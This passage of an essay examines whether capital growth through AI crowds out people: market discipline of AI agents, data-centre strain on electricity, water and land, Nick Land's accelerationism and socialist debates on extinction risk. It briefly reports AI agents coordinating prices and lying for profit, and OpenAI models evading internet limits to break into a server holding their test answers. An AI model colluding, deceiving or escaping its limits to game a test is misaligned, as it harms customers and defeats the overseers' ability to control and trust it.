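Perrier considers the objection that economists have known about bad agents, manipulation and hidden quality for decades. He agrees, but expects AI to make these problems far more common. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for efficiency, so a market that breaks one of them may still be efficient, but the theorem can't be used to show that it is.

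The condition about whose welfare counts matters most for the crowding out of people. In Korinek's model, machines could end up absorbing all of an economy's output, and the market would look the same whether or not their welfare counts. If it does count, that outcome may be efficient, since giving people anything would take it from the machines. But the outcome is inefficient if only people's welfare counts and some people are still alive, because they could have more without leaving anyone whose welfare counts with less.

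### What profit can and cannot discipline

The profit motive restrains an AI system when its misbehaviour costs the firm money and someone at the firm can act on the loss. An agent that uses half its computing time on useless tests raises costs, and a rival with a better agent can undercut the firm. This pressure is probably strong when failures are visible. For example, Anthropic's first shop gave away too much money, and within a year its successor was making a profit.

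When an agent's misbehaviour is profitable, someone else has to impose a penalty large enough to remove the profit. Suppose a false claim earns a firm $10,000 and the firm has a 5% chance of being caught. The fine has to exceed $200,000 to make the claim unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50%, a fine above $20,000 is enough. AI could help regulators detect misbehaviour, because agents leave written records. Andon Labs could read the messages in which Opus 5 discussed the law against price-fixing, whereas human managers who fix prices can meet in private. Regulators would lose this advantage if companies could delete the records or if agents learned to collude without writing anything down.

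Customers can also discipline firms when they learn the truth and can buy elsewhere. They will find out that a watch case is not silicone soon after it arrives, but they may never learn that four competing machines coordinated their water prices. Harm to people who are not customers is even harder for the market to restrain, because they have no purchases to withdraw.

A firm that chooses whichever AI model earns the most will not necessarily choose an honest one. GPT-5.5's win shows that honest models can compete, but if a model like Opus 4.8 earns less than one that lies, buyers may prefer the dishonest model unless they expect to bear the consequences of its lies. Those buyers could also push developers to put profit ahead of honesty.

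Even if market competition disciplined AI perfectly, it would only make AI serve the firm. In Pinter's model this is good for people, because they receive all wages and dividends. If firms stopped paying people, as Pueyo expects, lost profit would still push each agent back to useful work, but that work would benefit only the firms.

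## Data centres and the competition for electricity, water and land

AI systems use electricity, water, land and equipment no matter whom they serve. If machine industry is taking these things from people and other living creatures, the first signs should appear around data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. One terawatt-hour supplies roughly 95,000 American homes for a year.

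In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. To get from 485 to 1,000 in five years, consumption has to grow by about 15.6% a year:

485 × 1.156⁵ ≈ 1,000

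Data centres' share of world electricity is much less dramatic. The table's 2025 total comes from IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and its 2030 forecast comes from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| Terawatt-hours a year | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 485 | 1,000 |
| All other users | 28,115 | 32,600 |
| World | 28,600 | 33,600 |
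| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Data centres cause about a tenth of the growth in electricity use. The rest comes from other uses, such as factories, electric cars and air conditioning. Together, these other uses would get 16% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025.

### Why the growth rate is not a forecast

If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 15.6% a year and the world's by 3.6%, data centres would use all of the world's electricity by about 2062. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that nothing will slow the growth for 37 years.

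The IEA expects slower growth in the electricity use of data centres built for AI. They used 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply their consumption by 7.6. The agency expects it to triple over that period, which means growth of about 25% a year. Some planned data centres may also be delayed or never built. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. But according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, Bloomberg found that companies might delay or cancel nearly half of American projects because they cannot get transformers, switchgear and batteries.

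The IEA thinks consumption could also exceed its projection after 2030 if manufacturers clear these bottlenecks and people adopt the kinds of AI that use the most energy.

### How data centres raised household bills in PJM

Where data centres cluster, they use a much larger share of electricity than the world average. In Ireland they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. Their effect on bills is best documented in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. The region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

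PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and also for being available in a future year. It buys this availability, known as capacity, by auction. It forecasts that year's highest demand, adds a reserve, and then accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest. Every plant it accepts receives the same price. For the year starting in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt per day. For the following year it was $269.92, and it has since stayed at a legal maximum of about $330.

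In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) trace the jump mainly to data centres. A data centre can open within two or three years, but gas plants in the region have waited 7.4 years on average for an agreement to connect to the grid. When demand grows faster than new supply can be built, a small increase in demand raises the price of all existing capacity. In the auction for 2026–27, large new users raised total payments by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%. At those rates, a grid operator that would have bought 1,000 units at $100 each instead buys 1,007 units at about $181 each.

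A New Jersey home that needs three kilowatts at the busiest hour of the year would pay about $58 a year towards capacity costs at the state's 2024–25 price and about $365 at the 2027–28 price, even if its electricity use did not change. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the capacity market.

Joseph Bowring, who heads the independent company that monitors PJM's market, estimates that data centres are responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Spread evenly, the data centres' share would be about $440 for each person in the region, but businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay part of it. PJM (2026) notes that some suppliers have their own power plants or long-term contracts, so the auction total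 overstates what customers pay.

Much of the increase comes from forecast demand for data centres that have not been built. In January 2026, Bowring's company estimated that these forecasts had raised the latest auction price by 61%, compared with 4% for existing and committed data centres (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Watchdog*, 2026). Some of the forecasts will be wrong. When PJM checked seven areas in the summer of 2025, large new users in two of them needed at least 12% more power than forecast, while in three others none of the expected demand had appeared.

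High prices are supposed to pay for new power plants. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that only 7% of the $163 billion in capacity payments expected through 2033 would go to new supply. Most of the rest would go to companies that already own power plants. This transfers money from households to owners of capital, though many of those owners have nothing to do with AI.

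Governments have limited the transfer by capping prices. A cap that Pennsylvania's governor negotiated with PJM saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive, and the federal regulator has extended it to 2029–30. The cap does not add to the electricity supply. In July 2026 PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than its reliability standard requires, which leaves it with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts.

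A data centre can also lower bills. Suppose a region's power lines and plants cost $1 billion a year and supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the region has enough spare capacity to supply them, that falls to 8.3 cents. The IEA expects data centres to lower bills where electricity is plentiful and raise them where it is scarce, as it now is in PJM.

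### Air, water and land

Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection sometimes generate their own electricity. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, which is mostly Black and already had heavy industry around it. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, were 79% higher immediately around the site than before it opened, *Time* magazine reported in August 2025.

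A peak is the highest reading, so it can rise sharply even if the average barely changes. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants they covered, but those did not include ozone, which forms when nitrogen dioxide reacts in sunlight. The measurements track air quality rather than illness, and the neighbourhood's other factories would make it hard to link a particular case of asthma to the turbines. They are still good evidence that xAI's hurry to open a data centre made the air worse for its neighbours. In July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15 turbines, after environmental lawyers had counted 35 on the site.

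Water use is also concentrated in a few places. In 2021 Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used 355 million gallons, more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents learned this only after the city had gone to court to keep the figure from a newspaper. Google agreed to pay for a $28.5 million expansion of the city's water system. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres across the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home. The power plants that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much.

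Data centres need little land. Meta is building one of the largest on 2,250 acres of former farmland in Louisiana. If each of the 93 sites that Morales describes were that big, they would cover about 209,000 acres, equal to one in every 4,200 acres of American farmland. That figure leaves out mines, power plants and transmission lines, but it is far too small to affect the food supply.

The effect on the climate comes mostly from burning fuel. The IEA now projects that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026). Electricity use would more than double over the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 17%. In its April 2026 report, the agency expected data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide.

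Pueyo and Ellen both warned about waste heat, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. If data centres used a thousand terawatt-hours a year, their heat would average about 0.0002 watts per square metre over the earth's surface. The warming effect of human activity so far, mainly from greenhouse gases, is more than ten thousand times as large. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 15.6% a year, their waste heat would match that effect around 2095, but they would then use hundreds of times as much electricity as the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030.

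### Memory chips, turbines and electricians

Data centres also compete for things that people need for other purposes. In February 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had told investors it was struggling to buy enough of two types of chip for its phones and computers (*The AI boom is so huge it's causing shortages everywhere else*, reprinted on a blog as *AI Boom Causing Shortages Everywhere*, 2026). Francisco Jeronimo, an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected manufacturers to raise prices by 5% or more, sell less capable devices, or both. He thought some smaller phone makers might go out of business.

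Phones become more expensive because the companies that make their memory chips can earn more from AI. AI computers need high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so a factory gives up about three units of ordinary memory for each unit of high-bandwidth memory it makes. According to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, the three big producers had already sold most of their 2026 supply, and demand for high-bandwidth memory would probably exceed supply for at least three more years. In July, Axios (2026) reported that American businesses were telling the Federal Reserve about sharp rises in memory prices and tighter supplies of steel and transformers.

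Gas turbines are scarce too. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate that customers around the world had ordered 110 gigawatts of turbines by the end of 2025, when manufacturers could make only 60 to 70. The cost of a new gas plant has roughly doubled, to about $3,000 per kilowatt. Data centres contribute to the shortage, as do Middle Eastern countries' switch from oil to gas and the closure of old coal plants. The shortage also holds back power projects in countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines, where the electricity would mostly go to uses other than data centres.

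Data centres also compete with other construction projects for skilled workers. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that its planned data centres would need about 20% of America's skilled trades workforce, and the Washington Post's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) described a shortage of electricians, lineworkers and welders. Anirban Basu, chief economist of a construction trade group, said builders put data centres ahead of apartments, factories and health clinics because data centres pay better. He also thought other construction would probably have declined anyway because of tariffs, zoning rules, immigration policy and the cost of materials.

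All of these are cases of crowding out, but these supplies can grow, unlike the land in Korinek's model. Manufacturers can build more memory and turbine factories, and young people can train as electricians, though both take years. The boom has so far brought electricians more work and higher pay. Turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they overbuilt in earlier booms and would have idle factories if this one ended.

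### The rebound effect

AI is rapidly becoming more efficient, which could reduce the pressure. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

The rebound effect can cancel such savings. Suppose people run 100 tasks that each use one unit of energy, and engineers then halve the energy per task.

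| Tasks people run afterwards | Total energy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | The whole saving remains |
| 150 | 75 | Half of the saving is lost |
| 300 | 150 | Total use is higher than before |

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the last case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The tasks people use AI for also change. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. For example, suppose people ask 1,000 questions that use one unit of energy each, for a total of 1,000 units. A year later, a question uses only a tenth of a unit, but people have replaced 100 of the questions with agent tasks that use 500 times as much, or 50 units each. The remaining 900 questions use 90 units and the agent tasks use 5,000, so total consumption is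 about five times as high.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use per task is falling while data centres' total use is on course to double by 2030. This fits Pueyo's expectation that growing firms will use efficiency savings to expand, but it does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. People also use AI more because it can do more, and some would have paid for it even if each task still used as much energy as before.

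AI might also save energy elsewhere, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035. This is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what data centres are expected to use in 2030, and about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. The estimate assumes that companies overcome obstacles such as poor data and a shortage of digital skills. The agency separately calculated that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might use up the whole saving.

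### Local opposition and new rules

Opposition to data centres is spreading in the United States. Utility Dive reported in July 2026 that developers had cancelled some major projects, and that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoria. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped approving data centres for a year. That month, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents objected to its use of water in a desert. The developer responded by pursuing the project outside the city, with a cooling system that needs much less water.

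Other rules change who pays. Since July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator has required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they ask for, even if they use less. This makes it expensive to reserve power for a project that may never open. Virginia has approved a similar rule for its largest utility, effective January 2027. Under a 2026 New Jersey law, the state will shift more of the costs and risks to data centres. Ireland's grid operator had accepted almost no new data centres around Dublin for several years. In December 2025, the country's regulator decided to let them connect if they bring enough generation or storage to match their demand.

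Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring said they could not keep that promise under PJM's rules, because one auction sets the price for everybody. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. PJM has proposed a one-time auction to cover its shortfall and is working on rules that would connect large new users sooner if they agree to use less power when supplies run short.

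Operators are already paying for some equipment themselves. The IEA thinks they could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could support the grid as well as their own computers. They might also run 15 to 27 gigawatts of their own gas plants, mostly in the United States. A company that generates its own power is less likely to raise other people's bills, but its neighbours may be exposed to the pollution, as happened in Memphis.

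### Would an aluminium smelter do the same?

Aluminium smelters already use about as much electricity as data centres are expected to use in 2030. The world makes more than 70 million tonnes of new aluminium a year, and each tonne takes about 14 megawatt-hours, for a total of around 1,000 terawatt-hours. If companies had suddenly planned dozens of smelters in PJM's territory, the auction would have raised household bills in the same way. Turbines powering a smelter in Memphis would also have polluted the air there. These harms are serious, but they come from weak pollution control and from rules that make existing customers share the cost of new ones. Governments know how to fix both problems, whatever happens with AI.

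Data centres might affect people's incomes differently from smelters. A New Jersey family can usually cover another $300 a year from its wages. In Korinek's land example, people lost most of their land because machine income grew about ninety times as fast as theirs. Nothing similar has happened with electricity. By the IEA's figures, all other users have more than they had before.

The build-out still depends on people. Technology companies need outside investors, so the IEA expects the pace of construction to depend on whether those investors think AI will earn enough from customers. If investors lost confidence, much of the construction would stop.

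The larger argument, that capital growth through AI crowds out people, would need evidence beyond higher bills. One sign would be households using less electricity each year because they could not afford it, while total supply kept growing. Another would be data centres continuing to multiply after people had stopped paying for what they produced. The order in which a grid operator cuts off customers in a shortage would also show whether homes take priority. A 2025 Texas law requires the largest new electricity users to be able to disconnect in an emergency so that homes can keep their power. If technology companies became the state's main source of revenue, they would have good reason to lobby for homes to be cut off first.

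## Is the danger capital itself or the people who own it?

If a state let data centres keep their electricity while homes went dark, some people would blame the executives who had lobbied for it. Others would blame competition, since a company that gave up electricity for the public good would lose customers to one that kept running. Better owners would solve the problem if the executives were at fault, but if competition were the cause, new owners would soon behave like the old ones.

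Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, has taken the argument about competition further than almost anyone. He thinks capital is escaping human control and that people cannot stop it. Some investors in Silicon Valley have adopted a more cheerful version of his ideas. Socialist writers reject both versions, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whom to blame.

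### Capital as a form of artificial intelligence

In his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future". In his account, the invader is an artificial intelligence that must build itself from what its enemy, humanity, already has. Rios (2025) quotes the passage in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* and places it among early writings that Land now tends to distance himself from.

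He has kept the central idea. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, a short talk from March 2014, he said that a single question had guided his work for twenty years. "Teleological" means concerned with ends, so the title means that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. His evidence was that researchers were getting complex behaviour from simple robot parts without central control, and defenders of free markets described buyers and sellers in much the same way. This resemblance is weak evidence, since ant colonies also organise themselves without central control, and that doesn't make them the same thing as markets.

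Land argued more clearly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that mankind is capitalism's "temporary host, not its master." A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Capitalism, he argued, runs on positive feedback, in which trade pays for industry and industry produces more to trade, and nothing in this loop makes it stop.

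AI matters because it could improve the loop as well as enlarge it. In "Circuitries", a 1992 essay reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, Land distinguished a brief runaway process, which burns itself out, from a long one that keeps redesigning itself. The cotton merchant who starts with £100 and reinvests everything at 10% has about £673 after twenty rounds. If the merchant instead buys AI that finds better investments, and the return rises by one percentage point each round, from 10% to 29%, the £100 grows to about £3,445.

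### What can be tested

The idea of this loop rests on three claims that researchers can check: AI raises profits, profits pay for better AI, and the process depends less and less on people. The evidence so far is mixed, because the biggest spenders on AI have become more dependent on outside investors, who can withdraw their money.

Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, notes that in the 1990s Land also expected AI to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. That forecast looks much more plausible now than it did then. But the computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar forecast in 1993 without treating capital as a mind, so its coming true would not show that Land was right about capital.

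The idea that the future influences the present is harder to test, and Land's argument does not need it, because people's present expectations can have the same effect. If investors believe that superintelligence is coming, they pay for data centres that make it more likely. Land calls ideas that help to make themselves true "hyperstition". Tyler explains in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* that Land also uses "teleonomy" for systems that behave as if they had goals but need no conscious intention, like the traffic in Alchian's example.

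Land makes another part of the theory true by definition. In their 2013 *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek hoped to keep technological progress and get rid of capitalism. Land replied that whatever reliably speeds up society is capital. By that definition, if a socialist government built the world's fastest-growing AI industry, the industry would be capital too. The definition therefore can't be used to judge whether such a government could direct its industry better than a market would.

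Williams objected in e-flux's *Escape Velocities* that real capitalism offered slightly better consumer gadgets and political stagnation rather than the shocks Land had promised. AI has since made this objection much weaker. Tuomas points instead to the climate crisis, which could stop the process before it escapes from people. Tyler criticises Land for treating capital as an actor while neglecting workers, laws and class conflict. This is a serious fault because people can intervene in those areas, as Tucson's council did when it rejected a data centre.

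### Why Land welcomes what others fear

Land thinks it is too late to stop the process, because institutions need time to decide and the process leaves them less time each year. According to Rios, Land calls people's resistance to outside forces the "Human Security System" and sees it as another thermostat, always trying to restore the old balance. On this view, rules for AI safety are one more attempt to hold back something more capable than the people who write them.

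He also shows little attachment to the human species. In "Circuitries" he wrote that humanity "recedes like a loathsome dream". According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he draws on computer scientist Steve Omohundro's idea that almost any advanced AI would try to survive, gather resources and become more intelligent. Omohundro presented these drives as a reason for caution, but Land compares them to Nietzsche's will to power and regards the drive for intelligence as fundamental.

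None of this shows that the outcome would be good, since a process can be powerful, clever and impossible to stop and still be terrible for everyone it affects. Land's career illustrates that describing capital is different from approving of it. Tuomas notes that Land encouraged a feminist revolt against capital in a 1988 essay but was firmly on capitalism's side by 2007.

The New World describes his later move to the far right, including his belief in what he calls "race realism" and his contempt for universities, the press and other institutions that he thinks obstruct technology. The feedback loop does not imply any of these views, and many people who worry about the loop find them repellent.

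### What Andreessen and effective accelerationism changed

The American investor Marc Andreessen, an adviser to the White House, lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen borrows Land's loop and calls it the techno-capital machine. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes his wish, from the manifesto, that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever".

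Andreessen kept Land's loop, but where Land described humanity as its temporary host, Andreessen wrote that the machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He also advocated what Land had predicted. In his manifesto, he named enemies including "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics", which he would have had little need to oppose if nothing could stop the process.

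Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, falls somewhere between Land and Andreessen. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that life and civilisation spread by finding and using energy, and that people should help this along by building more powerful technology. The movement said in an early statement of its principles that it had no particular allegiance to biological life, which is much closer to Land's view than to Andreessen's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI training method reinforcement learning, took a similar position in 2023, saying that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession".

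### The case for growth

Andreessen's strongest argument is the historical record. By common estimates, more than four in ten children born around 1800 died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. Sanitation, vaccines and public health programmes caused much of this decline, but richer economies could pay for them. Growth has also benefited people who own nothing. The manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, mainly as lower prices.

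That figure is good evidence against the idea that owners keep whatever growth produces, but it describes an economy in which the buyers were ultimately people. If firms bought most of one another's output and paid nothing to households, as in Pueyo's scenario, competition could still pass on 98% of the value, but to other firms.

Andreessen also argues that delaying AI kills people, and he wrote that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, stopping it for a year would let six million people die, and they would be just as real as the victims of an accident.

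But by the same arithmetic, with about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The argument for speed therefore holds only if the danger is tiny or delay would barely reduce it. Andreessen thinks the danger is practically zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, also from 2023, he wrote that AI has no wishes of its own and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

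This addresses the fear of a machine with a will of its own, but not the fear that machines could do exactly what their companies want and still leave others without land, water or income.

### Socialists disagree about extinction

The dispute intensified sharply on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next decade.

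The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy discussed the resignation in *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026), an essay whose subtitle calls AI "capitalism's final destination". She was struck by how readily the heads of AI companies joined the discussion. They had not rallied around Meredith Whittaker, who opposed Google's work on military drones, or Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Roy thinks vague warnings of extinction suit the owners better than specific accusations, because such warnings make the companies look powerful just before the companies sell shares to the public. But she does not think the owners are merely pretending, since some have built bunkers.

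Richard Seymour, a Marxist writer, argues in more detail that warnings of AI doom serve as promotion in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which the website Africa Is a Country published as *The extinction pitch*. He uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that feeds on exaggerated claims and helps to spread them. Warning that a product could destroy the world implies that it must also be worth a huge investment. Seymour notes that such warnings have not hurt Anthropic, which its internal reports value at $965 billion.

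A warning can attract investors and still be correct, so Seymour, who accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, needs a separate reason to think they are wrong. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He thinks researchers who say that a model has a goal are describing a regular pattern in its output and mistaking that pattern for a cause.

This is close to Andreessen's toaster argument, and it creates a difficulty for a Marxist, because Marx thought the pursuit of profit had enormous effects even though a market has no inner life either. If a pattern of behaviour is enough to make capital dangerous, it could be enough to make software dangerous too.

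Seymour's example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. He argues that nothing went rogue, since the models did what they were told. But by his own account, they worked out that another company's server held the answers to their test, got around the limits on their internet access and broke in. Even if the models worked as designed, OpenAI failed to confine them, so careless owners and uncontrolled software can both be part of the explanation.

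Sebastian Wittekindt, writing for the Revolutionary Communist International, also rejects the extinction story. In *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026), he argues that models improve mainly because companies feed them exponentially more data and computing power. He calls self-improving AI impossible with today's technology because it would run short of both. He says AI's abilities come from books, code and pictures that other people made, so he sees AI as humanity's collective labour, which a few monopolies have taken without payment and now sell back to the public.

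Calling self-improvement by AI models "impossible" is too strong, because AI companies already use their models in research, and a shortage can slow self-improvement without preventing it. The argument about ownership does not depend on whether models ever improve themselves. If the public made the raw material, it has a claim to some of the profit.

Other socialists think this scepticism is a mistake. Nicolas Villarreal, also a Marxist, argues in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026) that current methods are on track to produce artificial general intelligence and that scepticism has distorted the left's analysis. Jacobin printed three different views within about two weeks. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* treated the existential risks as real and called for confronting the industry's power. Seymour's essay followed, and then Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical.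 It’s Already Here*, which said people should look at the damage AI is already doing. Non-socialists have made similar sceptical arguments, including the science writer Philip Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

Some of this disagreement matters less than it seems. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that private companies should not hold such power whether or not extinction is likely. Someone who expects AI to fail at anything beyond routine office work and someone who expects superintelligence can agree that a few companies should not decide how everyone else uses AI.

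### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer think the extinction story misidentifies the source of the danger. In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), they argue that an oil well is a tool that can extract oil, but once it is capital it has to, because its owners must make a profit or lose their place to someone who will. Even a chief executive is not free to want anything else, so there is a "will without a willer", a phrase that draws on Mark Fisher, a former student of Land's who moved to the left.

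Blix and Glimmer then explain why people attach this will to AI. Readers naturally imagine a mind behind any text, and machines now produce text. The only machines people have known with a drive of their own are those that have to earn a profit, so when people imagine an intelligent machine, they give it the appetite of a company. On this reading, the paperclip maximiser is a story about a factory that can never produce enough, rather than about intelligence.

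Blix and Glimmer call this a suspicion and add that people's fears depend on their position. A chief executive may experience the pursuit of profit as a personal ambition, while an AI researcher who could lose a job for discussing risks may experience it as a threat. A survey could test this by asking people in different jobs what they expect AI to do. But the source of a fear does not show whether it is justified.

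The argument can also increase the worry about AI. If the pursuit of profit already has effects that nobody can stop, as Blix and Glimmer say of fossil fuels, it is not reassuring that people will soon pursue profit with much more capable machines.

### How far a company resembles a misaligned AI

*Inhuman Intelligence* (Ecker, 2025) compares capital to a misaligned AI to argue that people already live under an alien intelligence. The comparison is useful because a misaligned AI pursues a measure that its designers chose badly, and profit is also an imperfect measure of what people need. Suppose a treatment for a tropical disease would help two million people who can pay $2 each, while a cure for baldness would help 50,000 people who can pay $400 each. The treatment would bring in $4 million in sales and the cure $20 million. A company that chose the baldness cure would be responding correctly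 to profit, but profit would be the wrong measure of what people need.

The comparison fails in other respects. Companies consist of people, who can refuse, leak documents or resign, as Coxon and Whittaker did. Employees also work at human speed, and a company cannot copy its best manager a thousand times overnight. These differences protect people today, but they shrink as a company replaces its staff with software, so the comparison is more accurate for the companies in Alexander's and Critch's stories than for any that now exist.

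Companies are also subject to laws that they do not write alone. American courts broke up Standard Oil, one of the most powerful companies in the world, in 1911. A large company can lobby against the law, but that takes time, and its opponents can usually see it happening. An AI system that could copy itself and hide might be much harder to break up.

A company also has no single goal. The Supreme Court wrote in 2014 that American law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else", contrary to the common claim that they must maximise it for shareholders. Companies balance the wishes of founders, lenders, staff and regulators, and their departments often work against one another. Calling a company a maximiser makes the outcome seem more certain than it is.

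A company's legal purpose may matter less than the competition it faces, though. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit, and OpenAI turned its business into one in October 2025. Coxon still accused both of racing. If he is right, competition kept both companies from putting the public first, even though their legal form allowed it.

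### Would different owners behave differently?

Owners have more freedom than Blix and Glimmer suggest when they say that a chief executive who makes too little profit will quickly lose the job. Meta lost more than $70 billion on its virtual reality division between 2021 and 2025, but Mark Zuckerberg kept his job because he controls most of the shareholders' votes. An owner with that much power could decide to build AI more slowly. Zuckerberg used his power to spend more on technology he believed in, which supports the view that owners' wishes matter.

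One cautious owner may change little if there are many rivals. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that none of them builds it is only about 35%. With two companies, the chance is 81%. Breaking up large AI companies, which many socialists want, would reduce the power of the people who run them but might make the race to build such systems harder to stop.

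This helps to explain why critics of capitalism disagree about "oligarchs". The English novelist Will Self, in *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master* (2026), criticises Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's book *End Times Fascism* for treating technology billionaires, nationalists and religious extremists as if they shared one purpose. He thinks they are symptoms of a system that would carry on without them. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, asks whether the large technology companies are the centre of a new pattern of capitalist power. Replacing particular owners would probably do more good if Toscano's suspicion is correct than if Self is right.

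Public ownership would be a more thorough change. Lu Zhoulai, a Chinese professor, argues in *技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身* (2026) that American AI serves financial gain and concentrated power, while China's government fits technology into plans for industry, security and social stability. He expects AI to tear capitalist societies apart because profits rise while labour's share of income falls. He rejects universal basic income as false socialism because the same people would still own the machines.

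A government has reasons to go slowly that a company lacks, because it has to deal with unemployed and angry citizens. But states compete too, and the Soviet Union showed that an economy can harm people even without private capital. From the 1960s, its planners diverted two rivers to grow cotton, and the Aral Sea, once one of the largest lakes in the world, lost most of its water. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a secret weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The planners were pursuing production targets and military strength, and the people who lived nearby could not vote them out or take them to court.

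## Proposals to develop AI in an economy that does not depend on growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues blame much of the danger from AI on the pursuit of economic growth. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably serve growth too, even at people's expense. Economies with very different forms of ownership can pursue growth, as Soviet planners and American technology companies both did by trying to produce more each year.

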